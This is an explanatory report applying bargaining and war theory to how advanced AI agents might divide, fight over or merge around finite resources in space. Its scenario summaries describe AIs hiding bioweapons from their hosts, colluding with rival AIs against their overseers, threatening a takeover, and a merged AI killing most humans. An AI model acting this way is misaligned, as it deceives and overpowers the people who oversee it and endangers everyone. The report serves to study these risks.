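# How Advanced AI Agents Might Divide Finite Matter and Energy

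## The question, the three outcomes and the basic terms

The question is what several powerful AI agents with different goals would do with a limited stock of matter and energy. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals and can control resources over a long time. Such agents could divide the stock, fight over it, or merge into one agent whose goals combine theirs. The problem overlaps with bargaining theory, the economics of conflict and the study of AI risk. Nobody has observed a bargain of this kind, so researchers rely on mathematical models, physical calculations, comparisons with people and animals, and experiments with today's much weaker systems.

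### What there is to divide

Matter is the raw material for computers, factories, spacecraft and anything else an agent wants to build. Usable energy is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or the fuel inside a star, as opposed to low-temperature heat spread through empty space. Location counts as a separate resource because a nearby star is worth more than an identical one that takes a million years to reach, and because two parties with different plans cannot both have full use of the same site.

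Some stocks, such as computing capacity and the material of the solar system, would come into dispute long before any star did. *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month scenario from a group that Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit AI research foundation. In it, the leading American company holds 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity, and 50 per cent after the government makes its rivals sell. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) count races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, and want early work on a legal framework for property claims there.

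Even a superhumanly capable agent can run short of matter and energy. Skill helps it get more out of each kilogram, but it cannot add kilograms to the universe or travel faster than light. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that colonisation cannot stay exponential, because every coloniser takes up some space. The robot economy in *AI 2027* would double in about a year if it ran without human trade. One tonne of machinery that doubled every year would outweigh the Sun after 91 years. By then its probes (uncrewed craft that can build industry and copies of themselves on arrival) could have travelled at most 91 light years. A sphere of that radius holds roughly ten thousand stars, which is enough for about a dozen more doublings. The sphere would keep expanding, but at a constant speed its volume grows only with the cube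 of time, so steady doubling would eventually exceed the matter within reach.

A finite stock leads to disputes when agents together want more than it contains. If each agent needed only one star to get everything it wanted, there would be enough stars for a great many agents.

### Division, fighting and merger

In a division, each agent controls a share of the resources and does what it likes with it. The share might be a region of space, a fraction of the energy, or particular stars. In a fight, each agent tries to take or hold resources by force or sabotage, and the fighting uses up or destroys some of those resources. In a merger, the agents replace themselves with, or hand control to, a single agent whose goals combine theirs, so no separate owners remain to fight over the resources.

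The two endings of *AI 2027* show the difference between a division and a merger. In one, American developers slow down to make their AI safer. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, then secretly offers a deal to its American counterpart, Safer-4. The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two jointly design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding task is to enforce the treaty. In the other ending, the developers race on, and the American and Chinese AIs again build a Consensus-1, but this one is a merged agent that replaces both of its makers and inherits the values of both.

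Dividing resources and merging goals can be hard to tell apart. An AI that polices a division must itself be very powerful, and whether it carries out a treaty or pursues a blend of its makers' goals depends on what they write into it. Agents might also divide most of space and fight along the borders, or they might draw lots. Gatlen, a forum writer, proposed the lottery in a reply to *AI 2027*, arguing that a weaker AI could hardly check that a stronger one was building their common successor honestly.

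AI agents that avoid fighting each other may still harm everyone else. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures among AI agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate even though others need them not to. The merger in *AI 2027* counts as collusion under this classification, since it avoids a war between the two AIs but the merged agent later kills almost every human.

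### Basic terms

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent prefers an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the usual assumption is that for each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

How an agent's utility grows with resources strongly affects how large a guaranteed share it would need to turn down a gamble. An agent has linear value if each further unit is worth as much to it as the last. An agent that wants to run as many computations as possible might value resources this way. An agent has diminishing value if each further unit is worth less to it than the last, as with people and food. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its share, so that owning everything is worth 1 and owning a quarter is worth 0.5. A coin toss for everything or nothing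 is also worth 0.5 to this agent, so it would prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to the toss. An agent with linear value would prefer a guaranteed share only if it were more than half.

The disagreement point is what each party expects to get if no deal is made. In Gatlen's lottery example, a war between two AIs would give the stronger a 40 per cent chance of winning and the weaker a 10 per cent chance, with a 50 per cent chance that both perish. Those chances of winning are the disagreement point. If the two instead agree to draw lots with odds of 80 to 20, and the loser accepts deletion, each doubles its chance of ending up with everything. A change like this, which leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off, is a Pareto improvement.

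They could also skip the lottery and split the stock 80 to 20. If both value the stock linearly, the split and the lottery are equally good. If the weaker AI has the square-root utility just described, a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 to it and a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2, so it much prefers the split. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting, and here it is wide. Economists and political scientists have worked for decades to explain why parties with a wide bargaining range go to war.

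Part of the answer is that the AI that loses the draw has a strong reason to back out. Gatlen asks how either side could ensure the deletion without gaining the power to delete the other first. A commitment is a course of action that an agent has bound itself to and that others can verify. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it later. One remedy is an enforcer, a body or system able to make all parties keep to a division. States do this for their citizens, but the most powerful agents have no enforcer above them unless they build one.

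### A deal at 50, 25 and 25 per cent

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which borrows Consensus-1 from the earlier *AI 2027*, describes three AIs negotiating a division of space. Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies. Deep-2 is the leading Chinese AI, and Agent-4 runs in the data centres of more than a dozen other countries. Deep-2 and Agent-4 work together, and both have goals that their human hosts do not share. In December 2027 they contact Elara-3 directly. They have built up conventional and biological weapons and are prepared to use them in a bid for control. But they care little about Earth, and they offer to leave it to Elara-3 in return for a share of everything else. After some bargaining, Deep-2 gets rights to 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 keeps 25 per cent for the United States and its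 allies.

Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing capacity and the trust of a government much more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts. The split between the pair and Elara-3 does not follow strength in this way. The pair get three quarters of the universe, even though they would probably lose a war and had put their own chance of a successful takeover at 10 per cent a few weeks earlier.

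In the scenario, this is because Elara-3 fears war more than Deep-2 and Agent-4 do. War would kill a great many people, and only Elara-3 cares about that. Elara-3 is also risk-averse, like the humans it represents, and prefers a small, certain share to an all-or-nothing gamble. Deep-2 and Agent-4 expect to become irrelevant if they wait, because the American side has more computing capacity to improve with, and they will risk destruction for a chance at whole galaxies. Their threat is credible because they would lose little they value by carrying it out.

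A rough calculation helps show which of these reasons matters most. Suppose all of space is worth 1 to Elara-3 and it would win a war nine times in ten. This is generous to Elara-3, since a failed takeover could still leave nobody able to enjoy the victory. If Elara-3 has linear value, war is worth 0.9 before the damage and the deal is worth 0.25, so the deal is better only if Elara-3 rates the damage at more than 0.65. With square-root utility, the deal is worth 0.5, and damage above 0.4 is enough. Diminishing value therefore reduces the damage needed to make the deal better, but Elara-3 must still regard the war as a disaster comparable to losing a large part of space. It could reasonably do so, since everyone it serves lives on the planet where the war would be fought, and the deal leaves it in control of that planet. In the two-sided division of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the stronger AI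 takes the larger share.

None of the three trusts the others to honour the agreement once circumstances change. Elara-3 might soon become clever enough to dispose of its rivals, and the rivals might, though this is less likely, acquire decisive weapons. So they design Consensus-1, which publicly enforces an arms-control treaty on AI and privately also upholds the division of space. Either job requires it to run on most of the world's AI chips, so the parties have to manufacture new chips that can run nothing else, which takes nearly a year. In the meantime they rely on cruder methods that inspectors can check by eye. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity, cut the fast links between the remaining processors so that nobody can train a new AI, search for undeclared machines, and watch for bioweapons. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips,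 and it holds the parties to the agreement when they leave for space.

The chip replacement discourages cheating while it is under way, as well as providing an enforcer once it is complete. *AI 2027* considers what happens if one side cheats when the process is 30 per cent complete. That side would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, along with all of its adversary's infrastructure. Cheating becomes less attractive with each new batch of chips, so the arrangement is most fragile in the early months, when little of the new hardware exists and both sides still have most of the old.

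The scenario illustrates a possibility, and its vivid details are not evidence that it is likely. Its author, who signs as Steven, thinks the deal could also plausibly collapse into world war, and he chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, and he was unsure whether the cause was his imagination or the situation itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, thought the course of events was a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. A commenter on the project's site pointed out a gap in the bargaining. Deep-2 and Agent-4 have to prove to Elara-3 that their weapons are real, yet they have worked hard to conceal them. This is a case of private information, which is something one party knows about its strength or aims that the others cannot check. Hammond and colleagues list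 private information and trouble with commitment among the main risk factors for AI agents that deal with one another.

### Where the question came from

The tools for studying this question are older than the worry about AI. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out the bargaining problem in its modern form, with two parties, a set of possible agreements and a fixed outcome if they fail to agree. Ten years later the economist Thomas Schelling analysed threats and commitments, and showed how a party can gain by limiting its own options. Jack Hirshleifer and other economists later modelled parties who split their resources between producing things and seizing them from each other.

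In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied this style of reasoning to space colonization. He imagined "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. He assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, since it is hard to see how anyone could police craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so an oasis belongs to whoever lands first. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier are the ones whose habits let them advance fastest, whatever the founders wanted. When Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors largely unaffected. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay unaffected for long, but conceded that someone would have to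 work out a model to find out.

Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg's *Space races* examined whether even very aggressive settlers would waste most of what they found or leave a good deal of it for later use.

People on AI safety forums had meanwhile come to the question from a different starting point. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a forum post, considers a world where humans control 99 per cent of resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1 per cent. An argument by Jessica Taylor suggests that these humans can expect 99 per cent of the universe. If they split into 99 groups, each controlling as much as the AI and copying whatever it does to gain influence, then by symmetry each group ends up with as much as the AI. But the argument treats the total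 stock of resources as fixed. A party willing to wreck part of the stock, or to risk wrecking it, can extract concessions by threatening to do so, and others cannot copy the threat convincingly if they care about the stock and the people in it. The story of Elara-3's quarter share illustrates this objection.

### The kinds of evidence

Formal models of war, bargaining, property and merger are the most exact evidence on the question. They show what follows from given assumptions about goals, information and strength, but not whether future AI agents would fit those assumptions. Physical calculations can set limits on how fast a probe could travel, how much an agent could reach and how hard a distant star would be to defend. They do not determine what agents would choose within those limits.

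People and animals provide the only long record of real division without an enforcer. That record can show that such arrangements arise and last, and under what conditions. It applies imperfectly to AI, since no animal can copy itself at will or let a rival inspect its mind. Experiments with present AI agents are a closer match because they measure what AI systems do when they compete for something scarce. However, the stakes are small, the settings are artificial and the systems are much less capable than the advanced agents this report considers. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests match behaviour in real deployments.

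## Why agents might fight when a deal is cheaper

War uses up part of what the two sides are fighting over. However it ends, both would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting used up. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war and asks what could keep two rational states from reaching such a deal. Many familiar answers don't resolve the puzzle. For example, the lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose a destructive fight over a settlement.

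### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B dispute a stock of resources of size 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a from the fighting and B loses an amount b, in the same units as the stock. If both value resources linearly, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

If a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, A prefers the deal to war when x is more than p − a. B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any share between p − a and p + b to war. The width of this range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from war, so it is above zero as long as either side loses something by fighting.

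Suppose A and B could fight over 100 units, with the winner taking them all. If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, war is worth an average of 50 units to A and 30 to B. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 units and B the rest leaves both better off than fighting. Where in that range they settle depends on how they bargain.

Fearon points out that the costs a and b are relative to what is at stake. Two parties with little to gain from each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do little damage. In space, the concern is the reverse. An agent that would use up one star system to win a galaxy loses only a tiny fraction of what it gains, so the range of deals that both sides prefer to war could be very narrow.

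Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it, and that the stock is finely divisible. It also assumes that both sides value each additional unit the same as the last or less, since an agent that prefers a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half may turn down deals that others would take. These assumptions don't seem very hard to meet, so we still need to explain why two agents would miss a deal that exists.

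### Secrets and bluffs

The two sides may not see the range if they disagree about who would win. If A and B are each certain of victory, each values war at 90 of the 100 units, and no split gives both of them 90. But rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other does not. Each should also realise this and doubt its own estimate. Both would gain by pooling what they know, so explaining war requires explaining why they don't.

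Fearon's answer is that each side also wants a better deal, and can get one by misleading the other. This can cause a war even when both agree on the odds of winning. Suppose p is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 10, but only B knows its own cost of war. A thinks this cost is 30 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If A demands 70 units, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts when its cost is 30 and fights when its cost is 10. The bigger demand brings A an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 units, which is more than 70, so A makes it and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

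A would learn nothing by asking B its cost, because B would claim a cost of 10 even if its cost were 30, in order to get the smaller demand. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already decided to expect some bluster from St Petersburg. To be believed, a side has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising an army, and such steps can themselves make war more likely.

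*The puzzle of war*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a game theorist's doubt that fully rational parties could keep disagreeing in this way, since theorems about financial markets suggest that they could not knowingly agree to disagree. I think this is a serious objection to explaining wars by mutual overconfidence, but a much weaker one to the example above, where A and B agree on the odds and A knowingly takes a gamble.

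Secrecy might be less of a problem for advanced AIs than for states, because an AI could in principle let a rival examine its code, while a state cannot let a rival examine its leader's mind. AIs might also draw better conclusions from what they see. Rational leaders should often take an opponent's stubbornness as a sign that their own military odds are worse than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders did this. However, an AI can show a rival one program and run another, and some of its most dangerous assets, such as knowledge of a software flaw the rival hasn't found, have no physical form that a satellite could photograph.

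Even perfect openness would not guarantee peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, which made it more willing to fight. Civil wars often last for years after both sides have a good idea of each other's strength. Powell looks for the cause in the parties' inability to make binding promises.

### Deals that will not last

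Suppose agents A and B both want a region that produces 1 unit of output per period forever. Both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Each side would lose 1 unit by fighting a war, and the winner would keep the stream. B would win a war today with probability 0.4, but A is growing, so from the next period on B's chance will be only 0.1.

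If B fights now, it gets 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If it waits, a war next period will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so A will be able to give B nothing without provoking an attack. The most A can offer B now is all of this period's output, which is only 1, so B attacks.

This calculation assumes, as Fearon does, that A dictates the terms in every period. Powell's version is more favorable to B and assumes only that A will never accept less than it could win by fighting. From the next period on, A could win 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting, which leaves at most 2 for B, worth 1.8 today. Adding this period's output brings A's best credible offer to 2.8. That is still less than 3, so B attacks in this version too.

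Both agents lose by going to war. If A could bind itself to give B 35 per cent of the output forever, B would get 3.5 instead of the 3 it gets from war, and A would get 6.5 instead of 5. A would gladly promise this now, but B knows that A would later gain by breaking the promise. B, the declining side, may therefore fight even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

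Powell's general condition is that no credible offer can prevent war when the growing side's discounted war value next period exceeds its current war value by more than the surplus that peace creates. That surplus is everything there is to divide minus what both sides could get by fighting now. Here the war value rises by 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and the surplus is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, so the condition is met.

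The speed of the change therefore matters a great deal. Suppose B's chance of winning fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in six steps of 0.05. War next period would still be worth 2.5 to B, or 2.25 today. Fighting now is worth 3, and A could make up the difference by giving B three quarters of this period's output. Smaller payments would be enough to keep B from fighting in each later period.

This problem looks worse for AIs than for states. A country's relative strength usually changes over decades, while an AI's could change in months if it finds a better way to improve itself. Deep-2 and Agent-4, in the three-AI story, are in B's position. They expect to become irrelevant, so they are willing to risk a war early. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away part of its new strength to avoid an attack, as European powers did when they let rivals take compensating territory. AIs have an advantage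 in doing this because software and research results are much easier to hand over than provinces.

A large advantage from striking first can rule out a deal in a similar way. If, in the 100-unit example, A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, then attacking is worth 65 to A and 45 to B after the costs of war. No peaceful split can give them 110 between them. This happens whenever the gap between a side's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second exceeds the combined costs of war. Here the gap is 30 percentage points and the costs are equivalent to 20. Repeated dealings don't help if a surprise attack leaves the victim unable to respond. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that sits down to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike.

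Matter and energy are also hard to divide because whoever receives them becomes stronger and can demand more. Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. In a model by Fearon that Powell examines, however, small transfers that shift the odds of winning only slightly do not lead to war, while transfers that make the odds jump can. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is certain only if the jump is at least 25 percentage points. Agents could hand over ore or sunlight a little at a time, but probably not the only factory that makes advanced chips.

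Agents might also fight because deterring an attack uses too many resources. Suppose A holds 60 per cent of the output in the region above but must use 0.2 per period to deter B. Peace is then worth 4 to A, while a war that A wins with probability 0.6, and that ends the need for deterrence, is worth 5. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Agents that expect to exist for millions of years would have to maintain deterrence for even longer.

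### Goods that nobody can split

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. For example, two princes cannot each have half of the Spanish throne, and a dispute over who would take it helped start the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war over an indivisible prize with probability 0.6, the two sides can instead hold a lottery with the same odds. If the prize is worth 100 units and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. But the loser can back out, as in Gatlen's lottery. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result, while war is still worth 30 to it.

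Dividing material resources should cause AIs less trouble than dividing thrones and holy places has caused states, because energy and most raw materials can be divided almost without limit. But an AI could still want something it can't get by taking a share, such as control over the goals of a single shared successor, or a universe in which nobody makes a certain thing.

### Settling by simulated war

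If war only serves to show who would win, two AIs might find out with less waste by simulating the war together, or by fighting a real one over 1 per cent of the territory, and agreeing in advance to treat the result as final. This is a more elaborate form of Powell's lottery, and it has the same weakness. A side that loses the simulation still has its real weapons. The agreement would have to disarm the loser, or hand its resources to something both sides trust, before the loser could change its mind.

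If a small war over 1 per cent of the territory decides who gets the other 99 per cent, both sides will want to commit everything they have to it. Limits on the forces would prevent this only if each side could check what the other had sent.

A simulation needs accurate information, but an agent can lose an advantage by revealing it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plan, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work.

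Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.85. War is now worth 75 to A. B still believes A's chance is 0.6, so it will concede at most 70. If A reveals the weapon, B builds a defence, A's chance returns to 0.6, and B still concedes at most 70. So A keeps the weapon secret and fights.

B could escape this trap by making a binding promise beforehand to give A 80 units if A proves that its chance of winning is 0.85, whatever defences B builds afterwards. A would then get 80 instead of 75, and B would get 20 instead of the 5 that a war would actually bring it. But B must be unable to break the promise after seeing the weapon, and it may have to expose its own secrets to prove this. B could also infer from A's request for such a promise that there is something to look for. A neutral judge that reported only the odds could keep the weapon hidden, but both sides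 would have to give it access to everything they own and trust it not to leak, so agents that can build such a judge have already solved most of their commitment problem.

### Demands locked in too early

AIs may become much better than states at making binding commitments. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows who would otherwise dominate. The agreement holds partly because AI helps each side commit to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such an AI could promise to cooperate if and only if its counterpart has made the same promise.

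The same ability creates a new way for bargaining to fail. In the example with 100 units, suppose A binds itself to accept at least 65 and B binds itself to accept at least 45. Either demand could be part of a deal that leaves both agents better off than war. Together the demands total 110, so the agents fight, and A ends up with an average of 50 units and B with 30.

A might take this risk knowingly, especially if it would lose little in a war. Suppose it could be sure of 55 units by waiting. If it locks in a demand for 65, it gets 65 when B gives way and a war worth 50 when B has locked in too. Locking in beats waiting on average if A thinks the chance of B giving way is more than one in three. If A would lose 40 units in a war instead of 10, that chance would have to be nearly four in five.

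*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center, describes how two AIs could get into this position. Before they bargain, each chooses a program that sets its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. The program can respond to the other side's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Until both have settled on a program and know each other's choice, each can commit to some constraints, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or keep preparing. Then the programs bargain. If they lock in incompatible demands, each agent carries out its fallback, which may be war.

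An agent might close its communication channels to show that a rival's early commitment cannot influence it. But the rival can do the same, and then both commit without knowing the other's plan and may guess it wrong. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best reply to what the other actually does.

DiGiovanni's model has only two agents, so neither has a reputation to protect with others. It leaves out the choices of human developers. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information, which removes the usual sources of bluffing and broken promises. War is still possible under these assumptions, but the model is qualitative and gives no estimate of how often it would occur.

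Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why agents might hurry to commit. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. Whoever commits first can exploit this, so each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying, but they use different textbook rules for a fair split. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

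Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit early, before they have thought the matter through. He also expects AIs to find drastic commitments easier than people do, since they can alter their own code. He was not certain that the problem is big, and an agent that can commit to anything can also commit to renegotiate when demands clash. Whether it would do so in time depends on how much it understood when it made its first commitments.

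### From war with humanity to war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between AI and people. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He excludes far stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with us. For the AIs he considers, he expects a significant risk of war because the two sides may disagree about their odds of winning, power may shift between them, and they may lack shared limits on fighting.

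Goldstein argues that humans and AIs could disagree about who would win a war between them because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Two AIs would face much of the same uncertainty. A rival AI could infer as little about the outcome of a war from a test score as a human general could. But part of the argument depends on one side being human. Goldstein expects people to be overconfident because many doubt that AI could ever be a real opponent, and he expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence in very different ways. Two AIs built by similar methods might make more similar forecasts.

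The argument from shifting power applies best to conflict between AIs, but it needs one change. Goldstein points to steady gains from more data and computing power, sudden jumps in ability, and AIs that improve themselves, all of which would leave humanity weaker relative to AIs. Two AIs may both be growing, and growth that leaves their relative strength unchanged gives neither a reason to attack. The danger comes from a sudden jump by one of them. Goldstein recommends a limit on self-improvement, which could reduce that danger, but the two AIs would have to bargain over it, and its terms would also shift power between them.

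Goldstein's remaining argument is that humans and AIs might struggle to keep a war limited. In his simple game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and its opponent gets nothing. Holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by using obvious stopping points that mean much the same to both sides, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would have few of these in common, because an AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return.

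Two AIs would each have data centres, power plants and factories, so they could agree to leave some of these alone and answer a violation in kind. But they would have no history of restraint to build on. The obvious limits might also do little to protect people. Goldstein notes that data centres may be inside cities, and two AIs that agreed to spare each other's factories could still attack the data centres.

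## How several agents would divide a fixed stock

Because war causes losses, some deals are better for both agents than fighting, but those losses do not determine which deal they reach. In the example with 100 units, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, which leaves 20 units to bargain over.

### Two rules for splitting the gain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for a rule that would pick one deal in every such case and meet four conditions. The rule should never pick a deal when another would leave both sides better off. It should treat two parties in identical positions the same way. Its choice should not depend on the scale used to measure either party's utility. Its choice should also stay the same if some of the deals it did not pick become impossible.

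The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which here is war. If A gets x units, it gains x − 50 and B gains 70 − x. The product (x − 50)(70 − x) is largest when x is 60, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40.

When both sides value resources linearly, as here, the rule equally splits the resources saved by avoiding war. A's 60 units match its 60 per cent chance of winning only because both sides would lose the same amount by fighting. If A would lose nothing and B would lose 20, war would be worth 60 to A and 20 to B, and the rule would give A 70.

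Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) replaces the last of Nash's conditions. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. In the example, A and B could each gain at most 20 units over war, so the result is again 60 and 40.

The two rules give different divisions when the most one side could gain from a deal falls. Suppose 38 of the units lie so deep in B's territory that A could win them in a war but could not get them by treaty. A deal can now give A at most 62. Nash's rule still gives A 60, because it would not have picked any of the lost options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the 20 units of savings in proportion to the most each side could gain, which is now only 12 for A but still 20 for B. A therefore gets 57.5 and B gets 42.5.

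### Patience and the fear of war

Conditions of this kind describe a good outcome but not how agents would reach it by bargaining. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived his solution from a model of negotiation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simpler model in 1982, in which two parties take turns proposing a split until one accepts. Each party wants to settle soon because it values later gains less.

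Suppose A and B bargain in this way over the 20 units that peace saves. One round of delay cuts the value of a gain by 10 per cent for A and by 20 per cent for B. Let x be the fraction A gets when A proposes, and y the fraction B gets when B proposes. A has to offer B only what waiting a round would be worth to B, so 1 − x = 0.8y. Likewise, 1 − y = 0.9x. Solving these equations gives x = 0.714, so A proposes to keep 14.3 of the 20 units, and B accepts at once. If the two rates were swapped, A would get only 7.1.

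Two AIs, A and B, could exchange offers in milliseconds and lose almost nothing between rounds. Patience would still matter, because the split depends on how fast delay reduces the gain for one agent compared with the other. If B loses value twice as fast as A, A gets about two thirds of the gain, however short the rounds are. An agent that wants to use its resources soon, or expects to fall behind its rivals, therefore gets a smaller share.

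The split also depends on how a war could start. Suppose A and B are equally patient, bargain over all 100 units and get nothing until they agree, but either can walk out and start a war. They settle at about 50 each, because war is worth only 50 to A and 30 to B, so neither would gain by walking out. Nash's split of 60 for A and 40 for B fits better when the talks might collapse into a war neither side wants, since each then has to consider how it would fare.

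A party that values each additional unit less than the last tends to get a smaller share. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that leaves the winner with 80 units and the loser with nothing. If both sides' utility is linear in their share, Nash's rule splits the 100 units equally. Suppose instead that B's utility is the square root of its share. War then gives B an expected utility of 0.5 × √80, or about 4.5, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 20 units. A still values war at 40 units, so Nash's rule gives A 61.5 units and B 38.5.

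Most of B's loss comes from its dislike of the gamble. If B valued every unit equally but expected only 20 units from war for some other reason, it would get 40. It loses the other 1.5 because its last few units matter less to it, so it gives them up more readily. B may not mind much, though, because its 38.5 units give it 62 per cent of the utility of owning everything, about the same percentage as A gets from its larger share.

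### When both sides are fair

In the example where no treaty can give A more than 62 units, suppose A's developers built it to insist on Nash's rule and B's developers built B to insist on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A demands 60 units and B demands 42.5, for a total of 102.5, which is 2.5 more than the stock contains. If neither gives way, they lose 20 units in a war over the 2.5-unit difference.

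Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in agents that learn by trial and error. In their simplest game, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the highest total, while Stravinsky gives the highest minimum payoff. A coin toss between the two concerts gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best by Nash's measure.

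All of these rules are impartial, because they would work the same way if the players swapped places. Impartiality does rule out some demands. If two players could receive either 15 and 10 points or 1 and 11 points, no impartial rule would favour 1 and 11, although the second player would prefer it.

The researchers trained agents separately and then had them play each other. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In games with several fair outcomes, agents did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same rule and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. In one game, where players collect coins on a grid, some agents mistook the other player's attempts at fairness for cheating and punished that player.

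Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow any rule on a list and would pick again at random when the other player seemed to be following a different rule. These agents failed to coordinate only when the two lists had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either of two rules ends up with the one its opponent prefers if the opponent refuses to use any other. Each developer therefore has a reason to build an agent that insists on a single rule, and two such agents with different rules get nothing.

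The agents in these experiments were simple, and each knew the other's payoffs exactly. More capable AIs could discuss their rules, and two that were 2.5 units apart would have a strong reason to compromise. They might still fail to agree if they had committed to their rules before they met, as the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example did.

### When two of three can take everything

With three or more agents, some can join forces against the rest. A division is stable if no group of agents could gain by overturning it together. Game theorists call the set of all stable divisions the core.

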